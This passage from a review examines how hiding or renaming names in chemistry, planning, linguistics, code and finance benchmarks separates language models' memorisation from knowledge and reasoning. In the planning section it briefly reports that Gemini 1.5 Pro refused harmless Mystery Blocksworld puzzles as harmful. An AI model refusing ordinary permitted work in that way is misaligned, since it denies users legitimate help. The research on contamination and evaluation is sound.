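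Knowing a molecule's real solubility could still help a model predict the new number, because the real value determines the new one exactly. The paper argues that this knowledge is essentially useless because the two values have a correlation of only −0.19, but correlation only detects straight-line relations. At level 2, a model that knows roughly how soluble a molecule is could learn the shape of the wave from 1,000 examples and work out the answer. At level 6, a model can't do this unless it breaks the code, and the correlations there were still 0.63 to 0.70. The model is therefore inferring from the supplied data, though it may be fitting a curve to character counts without any idea of chemistry.

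Molecular weight can be a misleading test because it is easy to predict. Anyone can calculate it from a SMILES string by adding up the weights of the atoms, and the string's length alone gives a fair estimate. In *Evaluating In-Context Learning in Large Language Models for Molecular Property Regression*, Joe, Song and Chang (2026) tested seven language models on 56 tasks with transformed target values. The models were nearly perfect on raw molecular weight, which the researchers attributed to shortcuts. When a nonlinear formula changed the target values, the language models' performance fell more than that of conventional machine-learning programs, which then outperformed them.

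The conventional programs could still find the pattern, so the transformed examples must have contained enough information to learn it. The language models had apparently relied on already knowing how to get a weight from a string. This result looks less favourable than that of the wave experiment, but Busch and colleagues gave their models 1,000 examples, orders of magnitude more than Joe and colleagues did.

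### When prior knowledge gets in the way

Masking sometimes improves a score. In the largest improvement in the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation on QM7 rose from about 0.06 at level 1 to about 0.44 at level 6. The 95% interval for the gain is 0.17 to 0.54, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Busch and colleagues suggest that masking stopped the model from relying on incorrect prior assumptions about atomisation energies.

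The intermediate levels support a narrower explanation. Level 4, which left names and structures visible, already produced a gain of 0.37. Scrambling the structures added almost nothing, so the model's knowledge of the molecules was not the problem. By level 4, the name of the property and the numbers had changed. The original energies run from about −500 to −2,500, and without examples the models often answered with values around 100 or with the wrong sign. The models may have learned something false about the property, or they may handle large negative numbers poorly. GPT-5's scores on QM7 also changed sharply between original and rescaled values, which Busch and colleagues attribute to the numbers. Either way, 0.44 is less than half of what the character counter achieved.

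The paper also reports that a few examples can be worse than none. In 19 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation was lower with 60 examples than with none, and in 21 of 27 it was higher with 1,000 than with 60. The paper interprets the drop at 60 examples as the result of a conflict between strong prior knowledge and too little data.

Another possible explanation is that the prompts differed. Without examples, the model only had to state a number. With 60 examples, it had to average the values of similar molecules, and 60 random molecules may not include a very similar one. In that case, a model with a good estimate of its own would have followed the instructions and replaced it with a poor average. Running the 60-example test with the simple prompt would distinguish between the two explanations.

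A cleaner test of prior knowledge requires a controlled mismatch between names and data. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, first measured how much names help when they match the data. They gave five models tables from 20 scientific datasets, with and without variable names, and scored the predictions by R², where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and negative values are worse than that.

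| Examples in the prompt | Gain in median R² from names |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.343 |
| 100 | 0.04 |

The gap between named and masked scores therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports how many examples the model had. With five examples, names raised the score in 93 of 100 combinations of model and dataset. Six of the datasets, which account for 30 of those combinations, came out after every model's training cutoff. Names must have helped in at least 23 of these 30. General knowledge of the variables can explain this improvement, which is hard to attribute to recall of specific instances.

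The gain also depended on correct names. When Ma and colleagues shuffled the names among the columns, the gain with five examples shrank to 0.046, and names from an unrelated field made predictions slightly worse than no names.

They then built 25 small tasks from known formulas, such as the one for how far a loaded beam bends. For a rectangular beam, the bending is proportional to

1 ÷ (width × depth³)

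Width and depth were equal in all the examples, so the examples could not show which matters more. In the test cases, they differed. A beam 2 wide and 1 deep bends four times as much as one 1 wide and 2 deep, but a model could distinguish width from depth only by their names. The models' predictions followed the names and usually reversed when Ma and colleagues swapped the two labels. With neutral labels, the models showed no preference.

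Next, Ma and colleagues replaced some of the examples with ones that contradicted the names, as if width played the role of depth. They scored the predictions from +1, for following the real formula, to −1, for following the reversed one. When all five examples contradicted the names, models with neutral labels scored −0.86, so they had largely learned the reversed rule. Models that saw the real names scored only −0.24. The names had helped the models when data were sparse but now hindered them, just as recognising a gene had led Zhang and Li's agents to keep the remembered answer. With 20 examples, the influence of the names faded towards zero as more of the examples contradicted them.

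Models differed widely in how much the names held back their predictions. Ma and colleagues express this as a weight, where 0 means that the names have no effect and 1 means that the model ignores the examples. The weight was 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash. Masking the names in these contradictory tasks would therefore improve Gemini 3 Flash's predictions greatly and DeepSeek-V3.2's hardly at all. But when the examples did not show which input played which role, Gemini 3 Flash had an error of 17%, compared with 46% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

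## Renamed symbols in planning, linguistics and code tests

Hiding a molecule's name can remove useful information as well as a cue for recalling answers. Formal planning problems avoid this difficulty because the prompt defines every action completely, so a solver doesn't need the names. If a model does worse when an evaluator changes the names, it has lost only the help of familiar words.

### One action under two names

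A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a list of permitted actions, and the solver must find a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. Each action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

In Blocksworld, a classic problem of this kind, a hand moves blocks one at a time to build particular stacks. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, published a set of planning tests for language models that includes a masked version, Mystery Blocksworld. This is how one action looks in each version:

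| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Action | pick up block *a* | attack object *a* |
| Preconditions | *a* is clear, *a* is on the table, the hand is empty | province *a*, planet *a*, harmony |
| Becomes true | the hand is holding *a* | pain *a* |
| Becomes false | *a* is clear, *a* is on the table, the hand is empty | province *a*, planet *a*, harmony |

A conventional planner is a search program that uses only each action's preconditions and effects, so renaming doesn't affect it. Another program can check any plan by carrying it out step by step and rejecting it if an action's preconditions don't hold or the plan misses the goal. Unlike a ranking of drug targets, a plan therefore doesn't need a person to judge whether it is good.

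Early language models nearly all failed the masked version. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested them on 600 problems with three to five blocks. These are the numbers solved without a worked example in the prompt:

| Model | Named | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 213 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 |
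| Fast Downward (conventional planner) | 600 | 600 |

OpenAI's o1-preview was one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. The earlier models each solved less than 5% of the masked problems, with or without an example.

Recall of Blocksworld plans may not fully explain the earlier models' results. When the researchers included a translation back to the ordinary words in the prompt, GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems. The translation should have helped much more if the unfamiliar words had merely kept GPT-4 from using what it knew about stacking blocks. GPT-4 apparently also had trouble applying the translation while planning.

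Everyday words can cause problems as labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the Mystery Blocksworld prompts on the grounds that doing so would be harmful. *PlanBench* also offers random strings as labels. o1-preview solved 224 problems with these, but the prompt's format had also changed, so the strings may not explain the whole difference from 317.

### Eight planning domains with and without names

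Newer models do far better. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025, revised 2026) generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains. A domain is a set of rules, such as those of Blocksworld or the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Some tasks have up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps.

The models received the formal rules and two examples from other domains, and had no tools. In the masked runs, random strings replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects. A validation program checked every plan.

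| Solver | Named | Masked | Named-masked gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 17.8 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, a planner that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, when the tasks kept their original names. With the names masked, it came within three tasks of the planner. The older GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks with the original names and none with masked names.

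The names helped Gemini more than the scores show, because it had to reason for longer without them. Its reasoning on masked tasks sometimes reached the limit of 65,536 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A lower limit would probably have widened the gap between its scores with and without the names, and a higher one might have let it solve a few more masked tasks.

Corrêa and colleagues also checked Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning text for signs that it had re-identified the domains. The model consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from the structure of their rules, but never named Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. The table separates these two groups because recognition can shrink the gap between named and masked scores, as the mixture formula for masked scores shows. It adds up the results by domain and applies Gemini's grouping to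 the other two models as well.

| Model | Four domains Gemini recognised | Loss | Four other domains | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 → 97 | 7% | 141 → 134 | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 73 → 43 | 41% | 132 → 109 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 → 12 | 76% | 107 → 81 | 24% |

Gemini lost seven tasks in each group. It still solved 134 tasks in domains it never named, so its high masked score doesn't depend on the domains it recognised. Recognising a domain also could not have given it a finished plan, because the tasks were new. At most, it could have recalled a strategy, such as moving every block to the table before building anything.

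Recognition may have helped Gemini even though its losses were equal in the domains it recognised and those it didn't. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 lost a much larger share of their tasks in the four domains Gemini recognised than in the others. If those domains are harder to solve without names, Gemini should have lost more there too, unless recognition helped it. But Gemini may cope better with random strings, and Corrêa and colleagues don't report whether the other two models recognised anything.

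The counts are also small. Gemini's net loss of seven tasks in the recognised domains combines losses of three, seven and one with a gain of four in Transport. There is no obvious reason why random strings would make a transport problem easier, so chance probably moves each domain's result by several tasks. Gemini could also have recognised one of the other domains without mentioning it.

### The same difficulty with different words

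Comparing named and masked problems is fair only if they are equally hard, and the simplest way to ensure that is to rename the same problems. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, a language model with public weights, the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times. Each time, they replaced a larger share of the names with meaningless tokens.

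They define a problem's structural difficulty as the length of its shortest plan, which renaming leaves unchanged. A standard planning formula can estimate that length from the preconditions and effects alone, by pretending that no action ever undoes a fact. Over three domains, its estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the true lengths. So a program can judge how hard these problems are without any help from the names, but the model's success depended on them heavily:

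| Names replaced | Problems solved, out of 40 | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 67.5% | 52% to 80% |
| 25% | 25 | 62.5% | 47% to 76% |
| 50% | 19 | 47.5% | 33% to 63% |
| 75% | 15 | 37.5% | 24% to 53% |
| 100% | 16 | 40.0% | 26% to 55% |

The model always attempted a plan. Its extra failures came from malformed actions and actions whose preconditions didn't hold. The checker also rejected any action name not in the masked rules, so a model that reverted to "stack" failed even if its plan was otherwise sound.

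With 40 problems, the differences between neighbouring rows mean little, and the intervals for the first and last rows overlap slightly. But those intervals treat the rows as separate samples, when every row used the same problems. Counting how many problems went from solved to unsolved, and how many went the other way, would have been a more sensitive test. Debnath and colleagues reasonably conclude that vocabulary affects success when structure is fixed. The result doesn't show whether the names helped the model recall Blocksworld strategies or just made the facts easier to keep track of.

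### How "attack" comes to mean "pick up"

Researchers can examine a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each token, to find out what it does with an unfamiliar label. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) did this with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with public weights, in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*. They wrote 14 more sets of labels for Mystery Blocksworld and tested the model on 300 four-block puzzles with each of the 15 sets.

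QwQ-32B solved 96% of the puzzles with the ordinary names and between 5% and 47% with the masks, depending on the labels, so the named-masked gap ranged from 49 to 91 points. It did worst when the labels suggested a coherent story, such as gardening or a court case, or formed reversible pairs, such as "open" and "close". Unrelated words lowered its score less, presumably because their everyday meanings did not suggest a competing set of rules.

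When the labels were random strings, QwQ-32B recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld and translated the strings back. It needed about 2,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for other masks. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that its training data included a version of Mystery Blocksworld, which can happen with any masked benchmark once it is public.

With the other masks, the model never mentioned Blocksworld. For each action, the researchers averaged the model's activations wherever the action's label appeared in the reasoning text, then compared these averages across masks. The activations for the same action became more alike as the reasoning went on, and their similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. Around then, the model typically stopped examining single actions and began combining them into plans.

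The researchers then tested whether these changes helped the model solve puzzles. They took activations from late in successful attempts and blended them into the model's early reasoning on new puzzles. Accuracy rose by up to 10 percentage points with some masks, though the average gain was smaller. Activations averaged over all the masks helped most. Averaging largely cancels what is specific to a word such as "attack", so the useful part seems to represent the action's role in the puzzle.

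Even random numbers improved accuracy when the researchers inserted them into the model's early layers. This fits the idea that everyday meanings interfere, since noise at that stage would disrupt those meanings.

This is good evidence that the model worked out what the labels meant while it reasoned, but weaker evidence that it did so without recall. The activations for masked actions also came to resemble those for ordinary actions late in normal Blocksworld reasoning. Kharlapenko and colleagues interpret this as an abstract representation shared by both versions, but a model that had recognised Blocksworld without saying so might show much the same activations.

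### Respelling a language

An evaluator can replace any word with any other in Blocksworld, but has to rename more carefully in a language puzzle, where the spelling is part of the evidence. The UK Linguistics Olympiad gives school students phrases in an unfamiliar language with English translations and asks them to infer the grammar, but a model that already knows the language can skip the inference.

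In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) masked 82 of these problems by changing the spelling. One concerns a Turkish suffix that means "without". It is *-siz* after e or i, *-suz* after o or u, *-süz* after ö or ü, and *-sız* after a or ı. Swapping letters at random would destroy this pattern, so each pair of vowels must be swapped with another whole pair. Swapping e with o and i with u, for example, turns *evsiz* ("without a house") into *ovsuz*, and the suffix still depends on the preceding vowel in the same way.

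Specialists wrote such rules for every problem and removed the names of the languages. The test has 6,995 items, made up of the original problems and up to six respellings of each. The best scores were about 0.59 on the originals and 0.48 on the masked versions. GPT-5 achieved that 0.48, but its score fell to 0.29 when Khouja and colleagues counted only the version of each question on which it did worst. As with the Blocksworld labels, a single mask can give a misleading result.

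Two further tests indicate what kind of memory was involved. In the first, the researchers removed the information needed to solve the problems. GPT-4o still got 8% of the original items right, compared with 2% of the masked ones. For instance, it translated "A doctor went to Wales" into correct Welsh, which requires knowing Welsh. In the second, they used five problems from the 2025 contest that had not yet been published online, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Masking still lowered the scores by a similar amount. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from knowing the languages, the equivalent of substance knowledge in chemistry, and can be explained without instance recall.

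Masked text may also be harder for anyone to work with. To test this, Khouja and colleagues randomly gave 172 people the original or a masked version of one of six fairly easy problems. People scored 5.7 percentage points lower on the masked versions, which the researchers attribute to the unfamiliar spelling. On the same problems, the average score fell by 8.6 points for all models and 5.8 for reasoning models.

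On these six problems, the reasoning models lost about as much as people did. This may not hold for the full test, where the gap was wider for some widely spoken languages, averaging 59 points on one Japanese and one Finnish problem. The human figure is also rough, because the 172 people were spread over 12 versions, or about 14 per version.

### Names as documentation in code

Renaming a program's variables and functions consistently doesn't change what the program does, but programmers choose those names to show what the program is for. In *When Names Disappear* (2025), Le, Pham and colleagues asked models to summarise code with and without its original names. GPT-4o identified a Minesweeper program and explained how a player wins when the names were present, but gave only a line-by-line description of updates to a grid when they were removed.

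When names were masked, GPT-4o's score for summarising whole classes, the larger units of a program, fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. Its score on solutions to programming contests fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. Masking removed little information from the contest programs, because their variable names are typically two characters long and the algorithm shows what they do. The larger fall is poor evidence of memorisation, because masking removed documentation that a human reader would also have used.

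Chemical names both label components and carry information that the supplied data may omit. In the BASF study, the data on azeotropes and miscibility gaps for separating water from dioxane served the same role as the rules in Blocksworld. Those data didn't cover toxicity, so the agent would have needed the name of its chosen entrainer to recognize that it was toxic.

Predicting a program's output is closer to planning, because the code contains everything needed. With neutral labels such as "var1", GPT-4o's accuracy still fell from 76.6% to 70.2% on the classes and from 82.9% to 75.5% on the contest programs. To check for recall, the researchers changed the inputs and counted how often a model gave the output that belonged to the old input. On the contest programs, GPT-4o did so 13 times with the original names, five times with strings of lookalike characters and twice with misleading names.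 These errors are better evidence of recall than the fall in accuracy, because a model that was only calculating would rarely produce the old output. They were uncommon, however, and DeepSeek V3 made none on the contest programs.

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) describes a similar test for agents that write code. The test renames up to 19 symbols in a software library and classifies the agent's use of each as correct, stale, mixed or invented. "Stale" means the agent used only the original name, which the renamed library no longer contains. A pass rate can't distinguish stale names from invented ones, since the program may crash either way.

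### Renaming a whole repository

Coding agents usually work on large projects with thousands of names. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test, contains 500 real problems from open-source projects. An agent has to fix each problem, and the project's own tests check the result. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) first looked for signs that models remembered these problems. They revealed each problem description piece by piece, without the code, and had experts check the model's answers for details it had not been shown. Each model showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the problems and recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%.

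They then masked the projects' own names for files, classes and functions, using a translation layer much like the one for masked share prices. The names of Python's built-in functions and of outside libraries stayed the same. The results are averages over three different masks:

| Model | Named | Masked | Change in number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | +63% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | +33% |
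| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | +112% |

Rewording the problem descriptions had much less effect, leaving both GPT models' scores unchanged and lowering DeepSeek's by two points. In one case from Django, a popular web framework, an agent took 37 actions with the original names. When the researchers changed the names and also reordered and rewrote parts of the code, it took 217 actions but submitted the same fix. In the fully altered projects, agents spent most of their extra actions finding the relevant code.

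The new names were not neutral, however. The mask could turn the class name "QuerySet" into "LedgerSuite", which suggests accounting instead of a database query. Misleading names can do more harm than meaningless ones, as Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, found with small models. They used 20 short functions from *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026), in which 50 computer science students predicted the output. The table compares the students with the two most accurate models:

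| | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |

Meaningless names barely affected either model, but misleading ones lowered each model's score by 11 or 12 points. Some of the drop on SWE-bench Verified may therefore come from false hints in the new names. The letters in the BASF study don't have this problem, because "B" doesn't suggest the wrong chemical.

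Chen and colleagues have some evidence against that explanation. They tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 problems reported after the model's release, both in their original form and, again, with names, layout and code all altered. It solved 19 (17.27%) in each condition. On SWE-bench Verified, the same changes had lowered its score from 46.8% to 35.6%.

The unchanged score on the new problems is weak support by itself. The agent's successes fell by about a quarter on the older problems, but a similar fall on the new ones would have been only four or five problems, a difference small enough to miss by chance. The number of actions is more convincing because it rose by 76% on the older problems and by only 8% on the new ones. If misleading names were the main cause of the extra work, they should have slowed the agent on both.

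## Why a lower masked score does not prove memorisation

An agent may design a good process for acetone and chloroform but a poor one for A and B for several reasons. Without the names, it may be unable to recall Luyben's flowsheet (instance recall) or to use substance knowledge, such as a true fact about chloroform that the supplied data omit. The names may also have helped it interpret the data, for example by identifying both liquids as common solvents. Or the letters may be harder to keep apart in a long calculation.

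Only recall of the flowsheet is memorisation of the answer. To find out which loss caused a gap, an evaluator needs a further observation that the other explanations don't predict:

| What the masked model lost | Observation that would single it out |
|---|---|
| Instance recall | The gap disappears on problems newer than the model. On older ones, the named answers reproduce arbitrary details of the published solution. |
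| Substance knowledge | The gap persists on new problems about the same substances, and closes when the evaluator lists the relevant facts beside each label. |
| Meaning | The gap closes when the evaluator says what kind of thing each label stands for. The masked model may also pick out the same evidence but interpret it differently. |
| Ease of tracking | A gap appears even with invented substances, whose names carry no information, and grows with the number of labels. |

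Keeping track of the labels probably added little difficulty in the BASF cases, which had at most five letters, but a masked software project can have thousands of labels.

Several of these losses can occur at once. If they simply add up, then

gap = recall + knowledge + meaning + tracking

and one measured gap cannot determine four unknowns. Some of the terms can also be negative, because what a model knows about a thing may mislead it.

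### Knowledge that misleads

Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, separated two effects of a company's name. Look-ahead bias occurs when a model has learned from its training data how the shares moved just after a news story. Distraction occurs when general information it has learned about the company interferes with its reading of the story. For example, a headline announcing that Google will report its third-quarter results for 2019 the next day is neutral. Look-ahead bias may lead a model to classify it as bad news if the model has learned that the results were poor, while distraction may lead a model to classify it as good news if the model has learned only that Google had a good year.

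They asked GPT-3.5 to judge headlines with the real names and with "Blahblahblah" in place of the company and its products. A simulated strategy then bought shares after good news and bet against them after bad news, for one day at a time. These are its average daily returns, in hundredths of a percentage point:

| Headlines | Period | Named | Masked | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web | Before training cutoff | 25.1 | 31.0 | 0.066 |
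| Collected from the web | After training cutoff | 16.3 | 11.1 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters | Before training cutoff | 10.7 | 13.8 | 0.017 |
| Thomson Reuters | After training cutoff | 6.1 | 12.2 | 0.064 |

Before the cutoff, when the model could have remembered the returns, it did better without the names. Glasserman and Lin argue that knowing the next day's return can only help, so the harm from distraction must have outweighed the benefit of recall. The gap of −3.1 for Thomson Reuters could combine no recall with a distraction effect of −3.1, or a recall effect of 5 with a distraction effect of −8.1. A large gap therefore doesn't prove memorisation, and a small or negative gap doesn't rule it out.

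One of their cases blurs the distinction. When a headline reported that Pfizer would buy Allergan for $160 billion, GPT-3.5 called this bad news for Allergan with the name showing and good news with it hidden. The shares rose 6% at first, but fell 15% when the deal collapsed six months later. The model may have remembered the collapse and therefore given the wrong answer for the next day. An agent that remembered Luyben's DMSO process could make a similar mistake if its project contained no DMSO.

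### What company statements lose

In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini 2,488 transcripts of calls between companies and investors, and asked how likely the rating agency S&P was to lower each company's credit rating within a year. The transcripts all came from after the model's stated training cutoff, October 2023, so it should not have been able to recall the outcomes.

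The researchers masked the transcripts in two ways. In one, a small program found names, numbers, dates and places and replaced them with placeholders such as "FIRM_1". In the other, GPT-4o-mini masked the text, and a separate model tried to identify the company and date. If the separate model succeeded, GPT-4o-mini also reworded the text. This cycle could run up to three times.

| | Original | Placeholders | Masked by GPT-4o-mini |
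|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that GPT-4o-mini could still name | – | 66.9% | 9.0% |
| Extra downgrade risk when the model's score is one standard deviation higher (points) | 6.1 | 4.7 | 4.9 |

The original text gave the most informative scores. Each of the three estimates has a standard error of about one point, so the differences between them are not convincing on their own. A regression that includes both the original and masked scores gives better evidence. In that regression, the original score still predicted downgrades, and the masked score added no detectable predictive power.

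Wu and colleagues also tested transcripts from the year before the cutoff. If the model had remembered those downgrades, its scores should have predicted them better than later ones, but they did not. This check assumes that scores and outcomes are related in the same way in both periods. When the researchers applied it to share returns, the result was significantly negative, which should not happen under their framework if that assumption holds. They discard the check for returns, but its failure there is a reason for some caution about the downgrade result too.

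The model could still have known from earlier years that a company was in trouble. But if the loss came mainly from hiding who the companies were, the mask that hid 91% of them should have done much more damage than the one that hid only a third. The losses were almost equal. (The placeholder program also removed more of the text, which may have evened things out.)

Restoring only the numbers and dates raised the figure from 4.7 points to 5.8, and restoring only the names of companies and people had the same effect. Letter masks like BASF's keep the numbers, so they should lose less this way.

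To see how masking changed the model's reading, the researchers had it score ten kinds of credit risk and quote a passage to support each score. After masking, the model sometimes quoted a different passage or none, and sometimes drew a different conclusion from the same passage. The researchers estimate that changes in the evidence caused about 41% of the lost predictive power, and changes in how the model read the same evidence caused the rest.

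In their example, news of 10,000 layoffs at a struggling retailer suggests deeper trouble, but the same news from a profitable technology company may suggest careful cost control. Masking turns both announcements into "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees".

Wu and colleagues propose a measure for finding the documents that masking has distorted most:

distortion = |A ÷ ρ − R|

R and A are the original and masked scores, both standardised, and ρ is the correlation between them, about 0.90. Dividing A by ρ allows for the average weakening of the masked scores. If R is 1.0, a masked score of 0.9 gives a distortion of zero, and a masked score of 0.3 gives 0.67. Masked scores predicted downgrades less well where distortion was high. Distortion can be calculated without outcome data, but it cannot show whether masking removed meaning or prevented recall unless the documents are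 newer than the model.

### A false name is not a blank label

An evaluator could also replace a name with a different, plausible name. *Memorization Over Reasoning?* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2024) tested GPT-4o on extracts from television series, films and novels. The model identified the source of 96% of the extracts with the original names, 82% with placeholders such as "P0", and 74% with substitute names. Substitute names seem to have hidden the source better, perhaps because they suggest a different character, whereas placeholders suggest none.

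The order changed when GPT-4o had to work out which character was speaking:

| Names in the script | No character descriptions | With character descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.1% | 47.9% |
| Placeholders | 16.7% | 26.4% |
| Substitutes, same language | 34.2% | 24.1% |
| Substitutes, another language | 35.5% | 28.2% |
| Same language, gender changed | 15.5% | 16.5% |
| Another language, gender changed | 20.2% | 21.8% |

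Without descriptions, placeholders lowered the model's score far more than ordinary substitutes did. Adding descriptions raised the placeholder score by almost ten points but did not help with the original names or the ordinary substitutes. The placeholders had evidently removed something useful that the descriptions partly replaced.

Names that changed a character's gender lowered the score much further than names that kept it. Unlike a placeholder, which leaves the gender open, a name of the wrong gender can contradict the rest of the scene. Jiang and Ferraro then replaced the names in six established tests with names from another language that also changed the characters' genders. The drop in score ranged from 0.7 points for answering questions about *Friends* to 17.2 points for identifying the culprit in the crime series *CSI*. Jiang and Ferraro attribute the large drops to reliance on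 memorised text, but the false information supplied by the mask could cause part of the drop.

In a later version of the paper, three people answered 100 questions with the original and substitute names. None thought the new names made any question unsolvable. Accuracy fell most, by 7.2 points, for the only participant who already knew the series. This is what one would expect if familiarity helps people too, but one person is very little evidence.

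If benzene were renamed "toluene", the agent would have to choose between a tool that returns a boiling point of 80 °C and its own knowledge that toluene boils at about 111 °C. A lower score would show that the false name had misled the agent, but would be weak evidence of how much it had relied on the true name. Invented names can mislead too. "Brenol" sounds like an alcohol because chemists end the names of alcohols in "-ol".

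### Names that describe the substance

A systematic name such as 1,4-dioxane describes the molecule's structure. Replacing the name with a letter removes that description, but describing the structure in other words reveals which molecule it is. A label therefore cannot keep all the structural information and also hide the molecule's identity.

Drug names contain less information, but often indicate the type of drug. The ending -tinib in osimertinib marks a drug that blocks a kinase, and -gliptin in sitagliptin marks a class of diabetes drugs. The evaluator can restore this information by writing "drug A, a kinase inhibitor". If the score recovers, the model needed the drug's class, not a memory of that particular drug.

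Reaction names can also serve as instructions. *Atom-anchored LLMs speak Chemistry* (2025) tested models on a step of *retrosynthesis*, which means working backwards from a molecule to the ingredients that could make it. The models did worse when the prompt left out the reaction's name, which the paper calls a "chemical anchor". To test whether they did worse because they lacked the information in the name, an evaluator could replace the name with a plain description of which bonds form and break.

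*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* compares three versions of its prompts. One gives the ingredients' real names and chemical properties, another replaces the names with labels such as "ligand_1" but keeps the properties, and a third removes the chemistry altogether. Scores with labels and properties were often close to scores with real names. The paper concludes that the models used the listed properties and did not rely only on what they recalled from the names.

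This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because three of the seven datasets involve choosing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and the researchers left those names visible in the labelled version. They did so because almost any property would have revealed the names. There are only 20 standard amino acids, and five well-chosen yes-or-no facts are enough to tell them apart. Similar scores on those datasets are therefore poor evidence about the effect of hiding names.

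### When recall explains only part of the gap

Measuring recall separately helps to show how much of a drop in the masked score it could explain. Busch and colleagues found no verbatim recall of solubility or lipophilicity values in models from 2025, but newer models recall more. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 12 datasets and found recall concentrated in five of the datasets. Two of those five contain solubility values, but none contains lipophilicity values.

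They then gave four models 100 examples from each of three affected datasets, with the names and structures either visible or masked. ESOL contains solubilities, and FreeSolv contains the energy changes when molecules move from gas into water. The last column gives the median error over all three datasets.

| Model | ESOL values recalled to three digits, named / masked | FreeSolv values recalled, named / masked | Error after masking |
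|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 48% / 6.7% | 31% / 4.8% | 34.9 times as large |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% / 0.9% | 31% / 1.0% | 16.9 times |
| Kimi K3 | 7.6% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 3.2 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14% / 13% | 6.7% / 1.0% | 1.8 times |

The two models that recalled the most also lost the most accuracy under masking, which is good evidence that recall had raised their scores when the names were visible. But Kimi K3's error on FreeSolv also rose, although it had recalled none of those values to three digits even with the names visible, so masking had made the task harder for it in some other way. Busch and colleagues therefore base their argument on which models lost the most accuracy, not on how much they lost.

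### Knowledge as part of the skill

Chemists who want help in the laboratory can reasonably object that masking removes much of what makes a model useful. Someone looking for the best catalyst and solvent for a reaction has no results before the first experiment, so any first choice better than chance has to come from prior knowledge.

*Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (MacKnight, Regio and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for this view. It uses six datasets in which other chemists had already measured the results of many combinations of ingredients and conditions. In each of 20 rounds, a model proposed a combination and received the measured result. One dataset covers 3 bases, 4 ligands, 16 starting materials and 24 additives, or 4,608 combinations, so the model could try only about 0.4% of them.

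The researchers compared 18 language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with random choice and six versions of Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far, then chooses the next experiment by weighing promising options against uncertain ones. Each method had 20 attempts at each dataset.

| Reaction | Measurements | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Suzuki coupling, conversion | 960 | Random choice already came close to 100% |
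| Suzuki coupling, yield | 3,696 | Bayesian methods did well |
| Buchwald–Hartwig amination | 4,608 | Anthropic and OpenAI models clearly ahead |
| Reductive amination | 768 | Anthropic and OpenAI models clearly ahead |
| Amide coupling | 648 | Language models did well |
| Chan–Lam coupling | 5,684 | Bayesian methods generally ahead |

The best language models matched or beat the Bayesian methods on the first five datasets. Their advantage was greatest where good combinations were rare, which is where a chemist most needs help. The exception was Chan–Lam coupling, a less studied reaction that required balancing wanted and unwanted products.

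The main comparison has no masked run, so it shows that models given the component names are useful, but not why. The models could have memorised some of the older datasets. MacKnight and colleagues point to amide coupling, where the models did well on data that was probably too recent to be in their training. This suggests that they used general chemical knowledge rather than recalling specific results, though it is only one dataset. Several models also improved on Chan–Lam coupling when they received the full research paper. This is less persuasive because the data came from that paper, which has "optimal conditions" in its title and may have given them the answer.

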